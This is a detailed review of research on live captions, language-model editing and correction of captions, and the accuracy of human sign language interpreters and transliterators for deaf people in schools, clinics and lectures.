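Researchers disagree about how fast captions can run. In *Effect of Caption Rate on the Comprehension of Educational Television Programmes* (2009), deaf schoolchildren watched three short documentaries. Both good and poor readers understood more at 90 and 120 words a minute than at 180. *Caption Speed and Viewer Comprehension of Television Programs*, an American report from 1999, found that deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers were most comfortable at 220 words a minute. People can feel comfortable with captions they only partly understand, which may account for some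 of the difference.

Shorter captions may also help poor readers least, although they are the people the shortening is meant to help. In *Parameters in Television Captioning for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Adults*, researchers varied the speed of captions and, separately, cut the text to 92 or 84 per cent of the original. Good readers understood more than poor readers and gained more from the changes in speed and, to some extent, from the cuts.

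### Four ways to change a caption

Language models can now edit captions in several ways, which carry different risks:

| Operation | What the model receives | What it should return | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live condensing | The last few seconds of captions | The same content in fewer words, almost at once | It drops a condition at the end of a sentence |
| Simplification | A finished sentence or passage | The same content in easier English, sometimes at greater length | It removes a qualification or a technical term |
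| Correction | The recogniser's text, sometimes with the sound | The same text with the misrecognised words put right | It replaces an odd word with a plausible but wrong one |
| Summary after the event | The transcript of a whole lesson, meeting or appointment | A short account of the main points | It invents a link between two remarks or names the wrong speaker |

Live condensing is the hardest to do well because the model has to select what to keep before the speaker has finished. If a doctor says, "You can go home on Friday if your temperature stays down," the model could display "Home on Friday" after six words and leave out the condition. Waiting for the last five words would add about two seconds of delay at an ordinary speaking speed. C-Print operators face the same choice, but they can see the room and often know the subject.

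Condensing captions works best when the reader can get the missing information elsewhere. Nam, Kumarasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Gaze Behaviour and Comprehension of Colour Commentary and Gameplay Captions*, showed 27 deaf and hard-of-hearing people live clips of ice hockey or basketball. Human captioners either captioned everything, averaging 181.5 words a minute, or left out the description of play but kept the commentators' opinions and analysis, averaging 150.5. Comprehension did not differ significantly between the two versions. Of the 26 people who answered a question about preference, 17 had none, seven preferred the reduced captions and two the full ones. Some said the full captions made them miss the game. Viewers lose little when captions leave out who has the puck, because they can see it, but a patient would lose information if captions left out what a doctor said about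 her temperature.

### Edited text or slower video

Arroyo Chavez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) at Gallaudet University tested whether language models could make captions less overwhelming. *Customization of Closed Captions via Large Language Models* compares four versions: verbatim captions, verbatim captions on slowed-down video, captions edited heavily by ChatGPT, and captions edited lightly by a model optimised for television. Participants strongly preferred the two verbatim versions, according to Gallaudet University's *Gallaudet experts weigh in on caption customization and other tech advances*. Thompson and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, summarise the result by saying that slowing the video helped more than editing the words.

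Slowing the video gives viewers more time without cutting any words. At 80 per cent of normal speed, speech at 180 words a minute drops to 144, close to the rate in the old guidelines, and the speaker's lips slow down with the captions. Edited captions no longer match the lips or the voice, so viewers who also lip-read or listen have to work out whether a difference is an edit or a mistake. This may be one reason participants preferred verbatim text.

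In *Motion Design Principles for Accessible Video-based Learning* (2024), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants who compared evenly slowed video with inserted pauses found the pauses more natural. They said evenly slowed video could look unnatural, especially when people were speaking, and one described a pause as "a moment to breathe". Slowing the visuals did not significantly change their ratings of how demanding the videos were.

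Neither method works unchanged in a live conversation, because software can't slow down a doctor in the room. But the doctor can pause after each point, which gives a lip-reader time to finish the caption and look up. The language models in the Gallaudet study are more than two years old. Current ones would probably edit more skilfully, but the edited captions still wouldn't match the speaker's lips and voice.

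### Simpler English

Simplification is for people who have time to read but find the English difficult. Jisc's *Exploring how AI can support deaf and hard of hearing students*, a 2026 article from the British agency for educational technology, says grammar, idioms and sentence structure can be barriers for students whose first language is British Sign Language. A model might turn "We're in the same ballpark" into "Our estimates are similar." The article suggests telling the model to use short sentences and avoid idioms, without removing technical terms unnecessarily or talking down to the reader. It also cites researchers at two British universities, who advise changing small sections at a time, checking every result and not asking for "easy read", which can produce childish text.

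Splitting a caption into shorter sentences can separate a rule from its exception. "You can drive unless the drops blur your sight" might become "You can drive. The drops may blur your sight." The new version is easy to read, but it leaves out that the patient shouldn't drive if their sight is blurred.

*AI_LectureNote* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a tool that students built to make transcripts of medical lectures easier to study. The lecturers spoke Korean with many English terms, which the speech recognisers often spelled out in Korean letters. A language model tidied the wording and restored the English terms. With one recogniser, the share of terms in English script rose from 39 to 71 per cent, but the meaning had changed in 34 of 282 sentences. With another, it had changed in 36. These counts include the recognisers' own mistakes.

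The researchers also checked 101 sentences whose meaning depended on a direction, such as "hypo-" (too low) or "hyper-" (too high):

| | Wrong direction | Direction missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recogniser | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| After rewriting | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Second recogniser | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| After rewriting | 9 | 4 | 13 |

In the second case, rewriting left fewer wrong directions but removed four. A student may recognise a wrong direction from a textbook, but has nothing on the page to check when the direction is missing. The test covered only four lectures, so the totals are too small to give a reliable rate. The researchers also gave all the lectures themselves, and one of them did all the marking.

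### Correction by language models

A correction model usually receives only the recogniser's text. It replaces words that don't fit their context with similar-sounding words that do. This can work well when the original captions are poor. In 2024, Fathallah, Bhole and Staab reported in *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* that ChatGPT-3.5 reduced the word error rate of YouTube captions from about 23 to 9.75 per cent.

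A transcript's error rate can fall even when a model adds new mistakes, because the rate combines the words the model repairs with the words it damages. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted the two separately. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcripts from ordinary speech recognisers, with and without the audio, then checked how many of the initially correct transcripts contained at least one error afterwards.

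| | Synthetic Russian speech | Russian audiobooks | English medical dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate before correction | 4.0% | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| After correction from text alone | 3.3% | 6.8% | 16.1% |
| After correction with the sound | 1.8% | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| Correct transcripts damaged, text alone | 18.1% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Correct transcripts damaged, with the sound | 2.6% | 3.0% | 6.9% |

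On medical dictation, correction from text alone left the error rate unchanged but introduced mistakes into about one in seven transcripts that had been right. Some were only spelling differences, such as a compound written as two words, but others could be dangerous. The recogniser had written the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", and the model changed it to "oxycontin", the brand name of an opioid painkiller. When it had the audio, the model produced the correct name. A reader might have questioned "oxyconosol", but "oxycontin" is a real drug and looks correct. The same model also changed "loss of hair", which was right, to "loss of hearing" when it corrected its own transcripts without the audio.

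Adding the sound does not reliably reduce errors. Another model, GPT Audio, also received it and raised the error rate by more than eight percentage points on two of the three collections. Kudryavtsev and colleagues also gave Gemini different instructions in the two conditions, so the sound may not account for all of Gemini's improvement.

Developers can instead limit what the model may change. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a corrector that also receives the recogniser's confidence in its output. On one set of recordings, it tried to change 75 per cent of the low-confidence sentences and 20 per cent of the high-confidence ones. It worsened 1.7 per cent of the high-confidence sentences. On a less familiar set, it worsened 5 per cent of the high-confidence sentences and 12 per cent of the low-confidence ones.

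*CARTGPT* (Wu, Kleiver and Jain, 2025) restricts the model further by keeping a human captioner in charge. The system searches CART text for places where the captioner has marked a word as inaudible or typed something garbled. GPT-4 corrects these places using the two preceding paragraphs and the matching passage from a speech recogniser, and another program reverses any changes it makes elsewhere. On almost 40 hours of recordings with added noise, the system got 89.0 per cent of words right, compared with 83.4 per cent for CART alone and 71.7 per cent for the recogniser. Sixteen deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated the corrected captions easier to understand than CART alone (4.4 against 3.7).

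The correction took only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, but 6 per cent of the corrected passages contained something with no basis in the speech, usually where the speaker was unclear or did not finish a sentence. Participants wanted the display to mark the words that the model had changed. A reader would then at least know, for example, that a drug name on the screen came from the model and that the captioner had not heard it.

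### Correction by people

People can correct captions by listening to the speaker, and they need less training than a stenographer. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested whether untrained people could do this live. Sixty hearing volunteers, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three. They watched a ten-minute German science video and corrected mistakes in the automatic text, which appeared word by word in a shared document. Another 15 people only watched the video.

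The groups cut the word error rate of the automatic text by a third, from 9.3 per cent to an average of 6.2 per cent, with individual groups finishing between 5.2 and 7.4 per cent. The researchers tried four ways to divide the work. Some groups edited freely, and some took turns with short sections. In others, the editors heard the sound with delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds, so that the later ones could catch what the first had missed. The fourth method combined turns with a proofreader who listened 10 seconds late. No method did significantly better than the others. Editors also removed 23 per cent of the punctuation errors, although the researchers had told them to ignore punctuation.

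Kuhn and colleagues showed the same video to 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in three focus groups to find out what accuracy readers would accept. The captions had a different error rate in each quarter of the video, and participants rated how understandable they were from 1 to 7. In the 24 complete sets of ratings, captions with 2.2 and 4.9 per cent of words wrong were rated clearly more understandable than those with 9.5 and 14.7 per cent. The researchers describe the original 9.3 per cent error rate as having medium acceptance and conclude that live correction brings captions close to the range that readers rate highly.

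This conclusion is plausible, but the study did not test it directly, because the focus groups did not see the volunteers' corrected text. The best group of volunteers produced text with an error rate of 5.2 per cent, while the focus groups rated captions with error rates of 4.9 and 9.5 per cent but none in between. Each error rate was also paired with a different part of the video, and some parts may have been easier to follow than others. Editors tend to fix the mistakes that matter most, so their text may be easier to understand than its error rate suggests. At a live event, though, some readers will have read a wrong word before an editor changes it.

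Correcting captions also made it harder for editors to follow the video. They answered an average of 4 questions about it correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched. Thirty-three editors said they could not follow the content at all. Asking a deaf pupil's classmates to correct her captions would therefore make it harder for the classmates to learn. Kuhn (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis that an open-source video platform now includes the correction method.

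The focus groups also asked for captions in general to be verbatim and to appear with as little delay as possible. On a 7-point scale of importance, they rated accuracy 6.2 on average, verbatim wording 5.6 and low delay 5.4. Thompson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that deaf and hard-of-hearing people prefer verbatim captions with short delays to edited captions with longer ones. That fits what participants said, but they never compared two such versions. The delays of 10 and 20 seconds applied only to the sound that some editors heard.

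Editing captions can mean bringing them closer to the speaker's words, as Kuhn and colleagues' volunteers did, or making them shorter or simpler, as ChatGPT did in the Gallaudet study. A reader can want the first kind of editing and reject the second without contradiction. The focus groups valued human work on captions, and one participant said, "A human being should still stand between AI and us". They also found human mistakes easier to forgive.

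### How a misheard word becomes a false summary

People may also need a summary after the event. Jisc points out that a student who is watching captions, lips or an interpreter can't easily look down to take notes. A patient may want a record of what the doctor told her. The model summarises from the whole transcript, so it has more context than a live caption offers. But the summary leaves out most of the words, including some that might have helped the reader notice a mistake.

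In this invented example, a nurse gives a patient advice about her diuretics, or "water pills", which can cause dizziness by lowering blood pressure:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The nurse's words | You're taking two water pills a day. If you get dizzy, halve the dose and call us. |
| Live caption | You're taking two water pills a day. If you get dizzy, have the dose and call us. |
| Correction from text alone | You're taking two water pills a day. If you get dizzy, take the dose and call us. |
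| Summary | Take two water pills a day, and an extra dose if you feel dizzy. |

In most American accents, "halve" and "have" sound the same, and they also look the same on the lips. The caption has only one wrong word in 17, and "have the dose" is odd enough that the patient might ask what the nurse meant. The corrector removes that clue by changing the phrase to the more fluent "take the dose". The summariser then adds the word "extra" to reconcile this with two pills a day, so the patient has clear written advice to take more of the drug when she should take less. The summary also omits the instruction to call, which would have given the clinic a chance to discover the mistake.

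Readers could rarely spot such a summary by its grammar. *HALoGEN* (2025) found few grammatical mistakes in summaries by capable language models, but the summaries often named the wrong people or things, or misstated what they did. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies mistakes in summaries of conversations. A summary can omit someone's contribution, attribute a remark to the wrong person, distort a speaker's view, add outside information or put events in the wrong order. If a patient asks, "Should I stop the pills?" and the nurse says no, a summary that confuses the speakers could say that the nurse suggested stopping them. This mistake is more likely when live captions lack reliable speaker labels.

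*DIAL-SUMMER* also tested whether language models could find these mistakes. GPT-5 was good at detecting omitted contributions and distorted views and somewhat less good at detecting wrong speakers, while one smaller model did little better than chance on most types. Even a perfect checker of this kind would miss transcription errors, because it compares the summary with the transcript rather than with the speech. It would not detect that a nurse said "halve the dose" if the transcript reads "take the dose", or that a speech recogniser had hallucinated a sentence.

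Some note-taking tools link each note to the matching moment in the recording, which lets a hearing student check a doubtful note by listening. A deaf student may not be able to follow the recording, so she also needs the original captions, with uncertain words marked. In the nurse's case, the original captions would at least show her "have the dose".

### The Edinburgh project for deaf pupils

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have worked on combining live captions and summaries in secondary schools. The Scottish Sensory Centre's *Captions and Summaries for Deaf Students Project* explains that they set out to solve a problem faced by specialist teachers of the deaf, who travel between schools giving tutorials. A deaf pupil may have 12 subject teachers, and the specialist seldom learns in advance what every class has covered and can waste part of the tutorial finding out.

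Under the plan, the pupil reads live, word-for-word captions during the lesson, using software that many schools already have, and receives a summary by email the same day. Because the summary arrives after the lesson, the pupil doesn't have to read it while lip-reading the teacher. The teacher of the deaf gets the same summary and uses it to choose the hardest ideas for the next tutorial.

The researchers, led by Rachel O'Neill and Peter Bell, first asked each participating teacher of the deaf to summarise five transcripts from their own school or service. They gave no rules for how to do it, because they wanted the summaries to reflect what teachers and pupils need. They planned to build an AI summariser that follows the same priorities. Pupils, subject teachers and teachers of the deaf would then give their views on the captions and summaries.

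To protect privacy, the project does not record children's voices, and a teacher can decide after a lesson not to use the recording. Without the children's voices, a summary may lack the question that prompted an explanation, or a classmate's answer that the teacher corrected. The university keeps the recordings, transcripts and summaries for two years.

The project page describes a design but lists no results, so it doesn't yet show that pupils learn more. Jisc describes separate work at the university, in which language models help human captioners correct the captions on recordings. Jisc reports promising results with specialist terms and authors' names, sometimes better than human editors achieve, but gives no figures.

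Pupils and specialist teachers could say whether the summaries are convenient, but their opinions would be a poor test of accuracy. The specialist wasn't in the lesson, and the pupil may have read the same wrong word in the live captions. The subject teacher knows what she said and could check each lesson's summary before it goes out, if she has time.

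## How human interpreters work and how accurate they are

Interpreters also shorten, reorder and reword what people say, but mostly because the two languages build sentences differently. Suppose a doctor tells a deaf patient, "Stop using the cream if your skin starts to blister." In ASL the condition normally comes first. The interpreter signs that the skin is starting to blister, raising her eyebrows to mark this as an "if", and then signs the instruction to stop. If she signed the doctor's first four words as soon as she heard them, she would be telling the patient to stop using the cream whether or not the skin blistered.

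Interpreters translate either while the speaker pauses for them (consecutive interpreting) or while the speaker keeps talking (simultaneous interpreting). Interpreters who work between speech and signing can easily do so simultaneously, because signing doesn't drown out the speaker's voice.

### From speech to signs

The interpreter first has to hear the words correctly. If she hears "blister" as "glisten", she can give the patient the wrong message even if she does everything else well. Locker (1990), in *Lexical Equivalence in Transliterating for Deaf Students in the University Classroom*, filmed six interpreters in American university classes and found that mishearing caused 17 per cent of their wrong sign choices.

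Next, the interpreter has to work out what the speaker means. Locker gives the example of "take", which means "write" in "take some notes", "use" in "take a few minutes" and "pick up" when a chemistry lecturer takes a beaker. Each meaning needs a different sign in ASL.

The interpreter then holds the meaning in memory until she has enough to build a sentence in ASL. Most of the errors Locker found arose when interpreters looked for an equivalent sign. An interpreter can understand a phrase and still pick a sign that matches the English word rather than its meaning. The ASL sign for a standing tree, for instance, is wrong for a "tree diagram", whose branches usually point down.

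While the interpreter signs the sentence about the cream, the doctor may already be saying "and keep it out of the sun", so she has to listen to one sentence while producing another. She also monitors her own signing and the patient's face, and corrects any mistakes she notices, but interpreters don't always notice their mistakes. Two weeks after filming, Locker asked three interpreters to retranslate the English phrases they had got wrong. None recognised the phrases as ones they had mistranslated, although they might have forgotten them by then.

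The other three interpreters made no errors of this kind, and they were the only ones with a university degree. With only six people, that is at most a hint that interpreters work better when they know the subject. All six were transliterating, showing the lecture in roughly English word order, so the results may not apply fully to interpreting into ASL.

### Why interpreters lag behind the speaker

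Waiting helps an interpreter much as it helps a speech recogniser, because later words settle what earlier ones meant. An interpreter also needs time to change the word order. *Testing the efforts model of simultaneous interpreting* notes that interpreters usually begin before the speaker has finished a sentence, but that an interpreter working from German into English may have to wait for a verb at the end. The doctor's ten words take about four seconds at an ordinary lecturing speed, and the condition doesn't start until the fifth word.

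In *Working with Active Interpreters*, Haualand and Nilsson (2019) prefer to call an interpreter's lag "processing time" because "lag" and "delay" suggest that the interpreter is merely late.

An interpreter who lags too far behind the speaker has too much to remember. If the speaker says 150 words a minute, an interpreter ten seconds behind has to remember the meaning of 25 words while listening to more. *Lexical density, lexical diversity, and lexical sophistication in simultaneously interpreted texts* cites a model in which memories start to fade after 10 to 30 seconds unless a person refreshes them, which is hard to do while listening and signing. The amount of material probably becomes a problem before fading does, since a list of names or doses can fill working memory within a few seconds.

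Dennis Cokely made the best-known measurements of lag in sign language interpreting. He recorded four experienced interpreters translating from English into ASL at an American conference in 1983. Two of them followed the speaker by an average of two seconds and the other two by four. Cokely reports in *The Effects of Lag Time on Interpreter Errors* (1986) that errors fell as lag increased, and he calls the expectation of perfect synchrony "naive". According to Jemina Napier's introduction to the second edition of *Sign Language Interpreting*, the interpreters with the shorter lag made more than twice as many "miscues", or departures from the speaker's meaning.

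Four interpreters are too few to establish that waiting caused the improvement. A more skilled interpreter might both wait longer and make fewer mistakes. But Cokely's recordings show that experienced interpreters can make many errors. Locker reports that the interpreters averaged 1.21 wrong or unjustified word choices per grammatical ASL sentence, and that about half of these seriously changed the meaning.

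Later measurements of lag are similar to Cokely's. At three lectures in the Dutch city of Nijmegen in 2018, four interpreters had average lags of between 1.9 and 2.9 seconds, although individual lags ranged from 0.3 to 11 seconds. Interpreters working between spoken languages typically lag by two to five seconds. Lags were much longer, often 10 to 16 seconds, at conferences in 1995 where interpreters worked into International Sign, a way of signing to audiences who use different sign languages that has few fixed signs of its own.

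An interpreter is therefore usually slower than word-by-word automatic captions but faster than the broadcast captions in the 2026 Gallaudet study. Even a three-second lag matters in a group, because a hearing colleague may have answered a question by the time a deaf employee has seen it in ASL.

### Omissions and errors

An interpreter who leaves something out may be making a mistake or doing her job well. Napier (2005), in *Teaching interpreting students to identify omission potential*, counts an omission whenever information in the original doesn't appear in the translation and its absence could change the meaning. She filmed ten interpreters translating a university lecture into Australian Sign Language (Auslan), then showed them the recordings and asked why they had left things out. Their answers led her to five categories, illustrated here with invented examples:

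| Category | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious strategic | Drops something to make the message clearer | Signs a point once when the lecturer makes it twice |
| Conscious intentional | Knowingly loses meaning because she doesn't understand a term or can't find an equivalent | Skips an unfamiliar chemical name |
| Conscious unintentional | Holds something back until she has more context, then loses it | Waits to learn which "bank" the lecturer means, then forgets it |
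| Conscious receptive | Can't make out what the speaker said | Misses a date because someone coughs |
| Unconscious | Doesn't notice the omission | Leaves out "not" and carries on |

Only strategic omissions are meant to help the deaf person. But in every category except the last, the interpreter knows something is missing and can ask the speaker to repeat it or tell the deaf person about the gap. The categories depend on interpreters' own explanations, and some interpreters may have described a lapse as a strategy.

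Major and Napier (2012), in *Interpreting and knowledge mediation in the healthcare setting*, studied how much such changes matter in a medical appointment. A real general practitioner and a deaf woman acted out the same consultation ten times, each time with a different Auslan interpreter. The patient had broken her ankle and wanted more pain relief, and the doctor then discussed her diet and risk of osteoporosis (weak bones). The researchers compared 412 stretches of the interpreters' signing with what the doctor had said.

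Fewer than a third (123) were close translations with the same content and a similar style. In 81, the interpreter conveyed less than the doctor said. The researchers judged 20 of these reductions to be strategic. Another 49 lost minor content, links between ideas or some of the doctor's tone, and the remaining 12 omitted or altered the core message.

In another 97 stretches, interpreters conveyed more than the doctor had said, usually for good reason. Auslan has no single sign for "dairy", so when the doctor asked about dairy products, one interpreter asked about milk, cheese and yoghurt. Only five of the additions contained wrong information.

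The 12 damaged messages and five wrong additions together make up about 4 per cent of the total. The true share of serious errors may be higher, because the researchers couldn't tell which of 69 substitutions were deliberate. It may also be higher in an ordinary clinic, since this doctor was used to working with interpreters, spoke at a measured pace and often paused. The deaf woman said all ten interpreters performed adequately, but she had taken part in the same consultation ten times and could have filled many gaps from memory.

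### Transliterators at three speaking speeds

Transliteration is a narrower task than interpreting, because a transliterator doesn't have to restructure each sentence to fit another grammar. Its accuracy is also easier to measure, because researchers can compare the output with the English item by item.

Jean Krause and her colleagues did this for Cued Speech and two other systems that American schools use. Signing Exact English uses a sign for each English word and adds signs for endings such as "-ing". Conceptually Accurate Signed English follows English word order but uses signs that fit the meaning, so "take" in "take notes" would not get the sign for picking something up. In each experiment, 12 transliterators with different amounts of experience worked from slow, normal and fast speech. *Cued Speech Transliteration* (2016), Krause and Murray (2019), in *Signing Exact English Transliteration*,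 and *Conceptually accurate signed English transliteration* (2025) report the results:

| System | Share of the message correctly produced | Variation in accuracy explained by lag | More experienced transliterators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued Speech | 54% | 3% | Generally more accurate |
| Signing Exact English | 42% | 8% | Somewhat more accurate |
| Conceptually Accurate Signed English | 61% | 3% | No more accurate |

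Faster speech greatly reduced accuracy in all three experiments, mainly because the transliterators left more out. Accuracy was also slightly lower when lags were longer, the opposite of what Cokely found. The difference in the task may explain this, because a transliterator doesn't need to hear the end of a sentence before she starts it, so waiting helps her less and gives her more to remember. A teacher who slows down would probably help a pupil more than a transliterator who changes her lag.

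These percentages don't measure the accuracy of ASL interpreters, who can drop an English word and still keep the meaning. A transliterator who drops a word has failed to show part of the English. The percentages are also averages over all three speaking speeds, including the fast one.

A pupil who depends on transliteration but reads English well might get more of a teacher's words from automatic captions than from a transliterator, if the teacher wears a good microphone. But Krause and her colleagues did not compare the two. Captions would be of little use to a child who can't yet read.

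People also understand less than an interpreter's accuracy suggests. A companion paper with the same main title, *Conceptually Accurate Signed English transliteration* (2025), tested eight people highly skilled at following this kind of signing. The transliterators had produced an average of 58 per cent of the message correctly, but the viewers understood only 40 per cent. The chance of understanding a message fell fastest once accuracy dropped below 65 per cent, probably because viewers then had too little context to fill the gaps.

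Mouthing (silently forming the English words) helped viewers identify words more than accurate signing did. It accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in how many words they understood, and accuracy accounted for a further 6 per cent. For the most important words, however, accuracy accounted for 15 per cent and mouthing for 6. Viewers were evidently lip-reading the transliterator as well as watching her hands, so a transliterator who signs correctly but hardly moves her lips may be difficult to follow. The transliterator's lag behind the speaker had no separate effect, but viewers were most likely to understand more than 70 per cent of a message when the lag was between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.

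### What pupils see in a classroom

A school interpreter may also leave out speech because she is doing something else. In *Parallel and divergent interpreting in an elementary school classroom*, Wolbers and colleagues (2012) followed one highly qualified interpreter who worked with a deaf third-grade pupil aged about eight or nine. Her interpretation closely matched what people said 33.2 per cent of the time, and she added or dropped some meaning the rest of the time.

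The two thirds that diverged were not all mistakes, because she often simplified or expanded the teacher's words on purpose to help the pupil understand the language and the subject. If a teacher says "Evaporation, remember, like the puddle", an interpreter might add that the sun dried up the puddle they saw on Monday. Heather Lawson adds in *Educational Interpreters* that more than 80 per cent of the divergences were omissions, some of which happened while the interpreter was tutoring or looking after the child, or had stepped back so that the pupil could communicate with someone directly.

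Even when the interpreter has a good reason to explain evaporation again, the pupil misses what the teacher says and what her classmates ask in the meantime. Wolbers and colleagues also found that the staff responsible for the pupil's education plan knew little about the changes interpreters made. A teacher might conclude that the pupil had understood the teacher's explanation when the interpreter had given her an easier one.

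Lawson found a similar pattern in a biology class for 15- and 16-year-olds. She divided almost four hours of video into five-second intervals. The interpreter translated at least part of the speech in 36 per cent of them and none of it in 40 per cent. Most of the rest contained silence or pupils' comments that Lawson did not count. The interpreter taught the student directly in nearly 60 per cent of the intervals. She met her school system's requirements but held no interpreting credentials. Lawson studied a single interpreter, as did Wolbers and colleagues, so their percentages don't show what is typical.

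### Assessment scores of school interpreters

American schools mostly judge interpreters by the Educational Interpreter Performance Assessment (EIPA). Assessors rate 37 skills from 0 to 5 and average the scores. A score of 1 means beginner, 3 intermediate and 5 advanced. Interpreters can take the test in ASL, in a form of signing that follows English closely, or in a mixture of the two.

About a third of people who take the test score 3.5 or higher, and fewer than a fifth score 4.0 or higher, according to Deborah Cates and Julie Delkamiller in *The Impact of Sign Language Interpreter Skill on Education Outcomes*. These proportions had barely changed in more than a decade. In 2021, 34 American states required a score of 3.5 or 4.0, so roughly two thirds of test-takers scored below even the lower minimum. Some of them may never have worked in a school, or may have improved before they did,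 but many states grant waivers that let people start work before they reach the minimum.

An interpreter who scores 3.0 conveys roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the information. Cates and Delkamiller say that mostly words and phrases come through, while emphasis and the connections between ideas suffer most. If a teacher says, "The river flooded because the dam broke, even though it hadn't rained," a pupil might see signs for the river, the flood, the dam and the rain, and conclude that rain caused the flood.

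The least skilled interpreters often work with the youngest children, who are still learning language. A six-year-old can't tell whether a lesson is confusing because the subject is hard or because the interpreting is poor, and many schools employ nobody who could tell either. EIPA scores measure interpreters' performance on a test, not how much pupils learn.

### What an interpreter adds to a conversation

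An interpreter can notice that communication is failing and respond. In one consultation that Major and Napier studied, the doctor mentioned osteoporosis, and the patient smiled and shook her head. The doctor then asked whether she had ever come across the word. Instead of translating the question, the interpreter answered for the patient, "No what- sorry what's osteoporosis?" Captions would have shown the name of the disease correctly, but the patient would have had to say herself that she didn't know it.

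Such initiative is risky. In the same example, the interpreter gave the doctor an answer that the patient hadn't stated. If her smile had meant "Yes, my mother had it", the doctor would have recorded a false answer. An interpreter who isn't sure can ask the patient first.

Interpreters also manage who speaks when. In *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation*, Melanie Metzger describes a college class in which everyone was talking at once until the interpreter said, "One at a time please." The discussion stopped and resumed with one speaker at a time. An interpreter can show who is speaking by pointing to the person or signing a name, and she can ask a speaker to repeat a dose she didn't hear. If a doctor and patient are talking about different operations, she can tell them both there seems to be a misunderstanding.

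Haualand and Nilsson say that people work with an interpreter and share responsibility for the conversation. They object to saying that people "use" an interpreter, because the phrase makes the interpreter sound like a telephone line. A doctor makes the interpreter more accurate by looking at the patient, pausing after each point and explaining unfamiliar terms.

An interpreter's face and movements can convey tone, but tone can also get lost. When the doctor in Major and Napier's study said that "probably what we would do" was prescribe a vitamin D tablet, one interpreter signed that they would have to give the patient tablets. The medical content was right, but the doctor seemed more forceful than she was. Such changes can matter even more in court. Major and Napier cite a study of 17 Spanish–English court hearings in which interpreters often conveyed the content of witnesses' answers accurately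 but changed the style, for example by removing hesitations. This could affect how credible a witness seemed.

Some conversations need two interpreters, one deaf and one hearing. At a medical appointment, for example, the hearing interpreter signs what the doctor says, and the deaf interpreter reworks it into signing that suits the patient. They relay the patient's answers in the reverse order. This can help someone who learned a sign language late, grew up with a foreign one or signs differently because of an injury. A deaf interpreter who has signed since childhood may recognise an unusual sign that a hearing colleague doesn't know. The arrangement takes longer and adds another step where meaning can change. Hanquet, Meurant and Etienne (2024) point out that the interpreters have to adapt to each other as they work, and that there is little research on this.

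### Interpreting by video

In video remote interpreting, the interpreter works from another building and appears on a tablet or a screen on wheels. A camera shows her the patient, and a microphone picks up the staff. Because she doesn't have to travel, a hospital can reach her within minutes and pay only for the time it needs.

A video interpreter sees only what the camera shows and hears every voice through the same loudspeaker. Sean Gerlis, a deaf advocate in New York State, described an emergency visit during which staff talked over each other while he was in pain. "And the interpreter has no idea who is talking," he told News 12 (*Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare*, 2026). An interpreter in the room could have seen who was talking and moved to where Gerlis could see her. With a video interpreter, someone has to move the screen whenever the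 patient turns over or a nurse steps in front of it.

If a weak connection freezes the picture for two seconds, the patient can miss a whole clause, and the interpreter may not know it happened. A small or blurred picture makes finger-spelled drug names particularly hard to read.

*Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Health Care* (Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and Kushalnagar, 2019) analysed a survey of deaf adults in the United States from 2016 to 2018. According to a review, *Video Relay Interpretation and Overcoming Barriers in Health Care for Deaf Users*, 228 patients (41 per cent) rated the quality of video remote interpreting as satisfactory and 327 (59 per cent) did not. The ratings don't separate bad connections from bad interpreting, and connections may have improved since. They also don't show how the same patients would have rated an interpreter in the room.

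Some hospitals now treat video interpreting as a stopgap. The group that runs Good Samaritan Hospital, north of New York City, told News 12 that patients can request an in-person interpreter and that it sometimes uses video until one arrives. Another hospital nearby said it keeps video for emergencies. Emergencies leave no time to book an in-person interpreter, but they are also when several people are most likely to talk at once and a patient is least able to hold up a tablet.

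### Too few interpreters

Deaf patients often can't get a qualified interpreter when they need one. *What are Deaf sign language users' experiences as patients in healthcare services?*, a research review, found that interpreters were hard to book at short notice and that waiting for one could delay care. Some health services booked unqualified people, either because staff didn't know the difference or because nobody else was free. Patients then left with only part of the information and lost trust in the appointment.

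According to Major and Napier, Australia had about 300 regularly available Auslan interpreters for a signing deaf population of roughly 6,500, or one for every 22 people. Hospitals, courts, colleges and employers had to share these interpreters. About 70 per cent held only the entry-level accreditation, which certified that they were safe to practise but fell below the level regarded as the ideal minimum. These figures are more than a decade old and don't show how many requests went unfilled.

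In the United States, schools compete for the same interpreters. Cates and Delkamiller report that about half of the graduates of interpreter training programmes work in schools full-time, and that about 30 per cent start there straight after graduating. On average, graduates with a bachelor's degree need another two years to gain national certification, and those with a two-year associate's degree need three. Many therefore start in classrooms before they have the certificate that a hospital or court might ask for, and the student relying on them may be too young to notice a mistake.

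## How much deaf people understand from text and from interpreting

In two American surveys, deaf college students said they understood more from live text than from an interpreter, but neither survey tested how much they understood. *Benefits of Sign Language Interpreting and Text Alternatives* (Marschark, Leigh and colleagues, 2006) reported four experiments that tested deaf students on lectures, lessons and television programmes they had just watched.

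### Two experiments with college lectures

The first experiment took place at the Rochester Institute of Technology, an American university that includes a college for deaf students. Ninety-five deaf students, nearly all with severe or profound hearing loss, and 32 hearing students each watched a video of a 15-minute introductory lecture on soil mechanics or visual perception. The lecturers used no slides. Some deaf students saw life-sized projections of the lecturer and an interpreter, some saw the lecturer and read C-Print on a laptop, and some had both the interpreter and C-Print. The laptop showed up to 25 lines of the operator's condensed text, so students who looked away could find what they had missed. Everyone then answered 15 multiple-choice questions.

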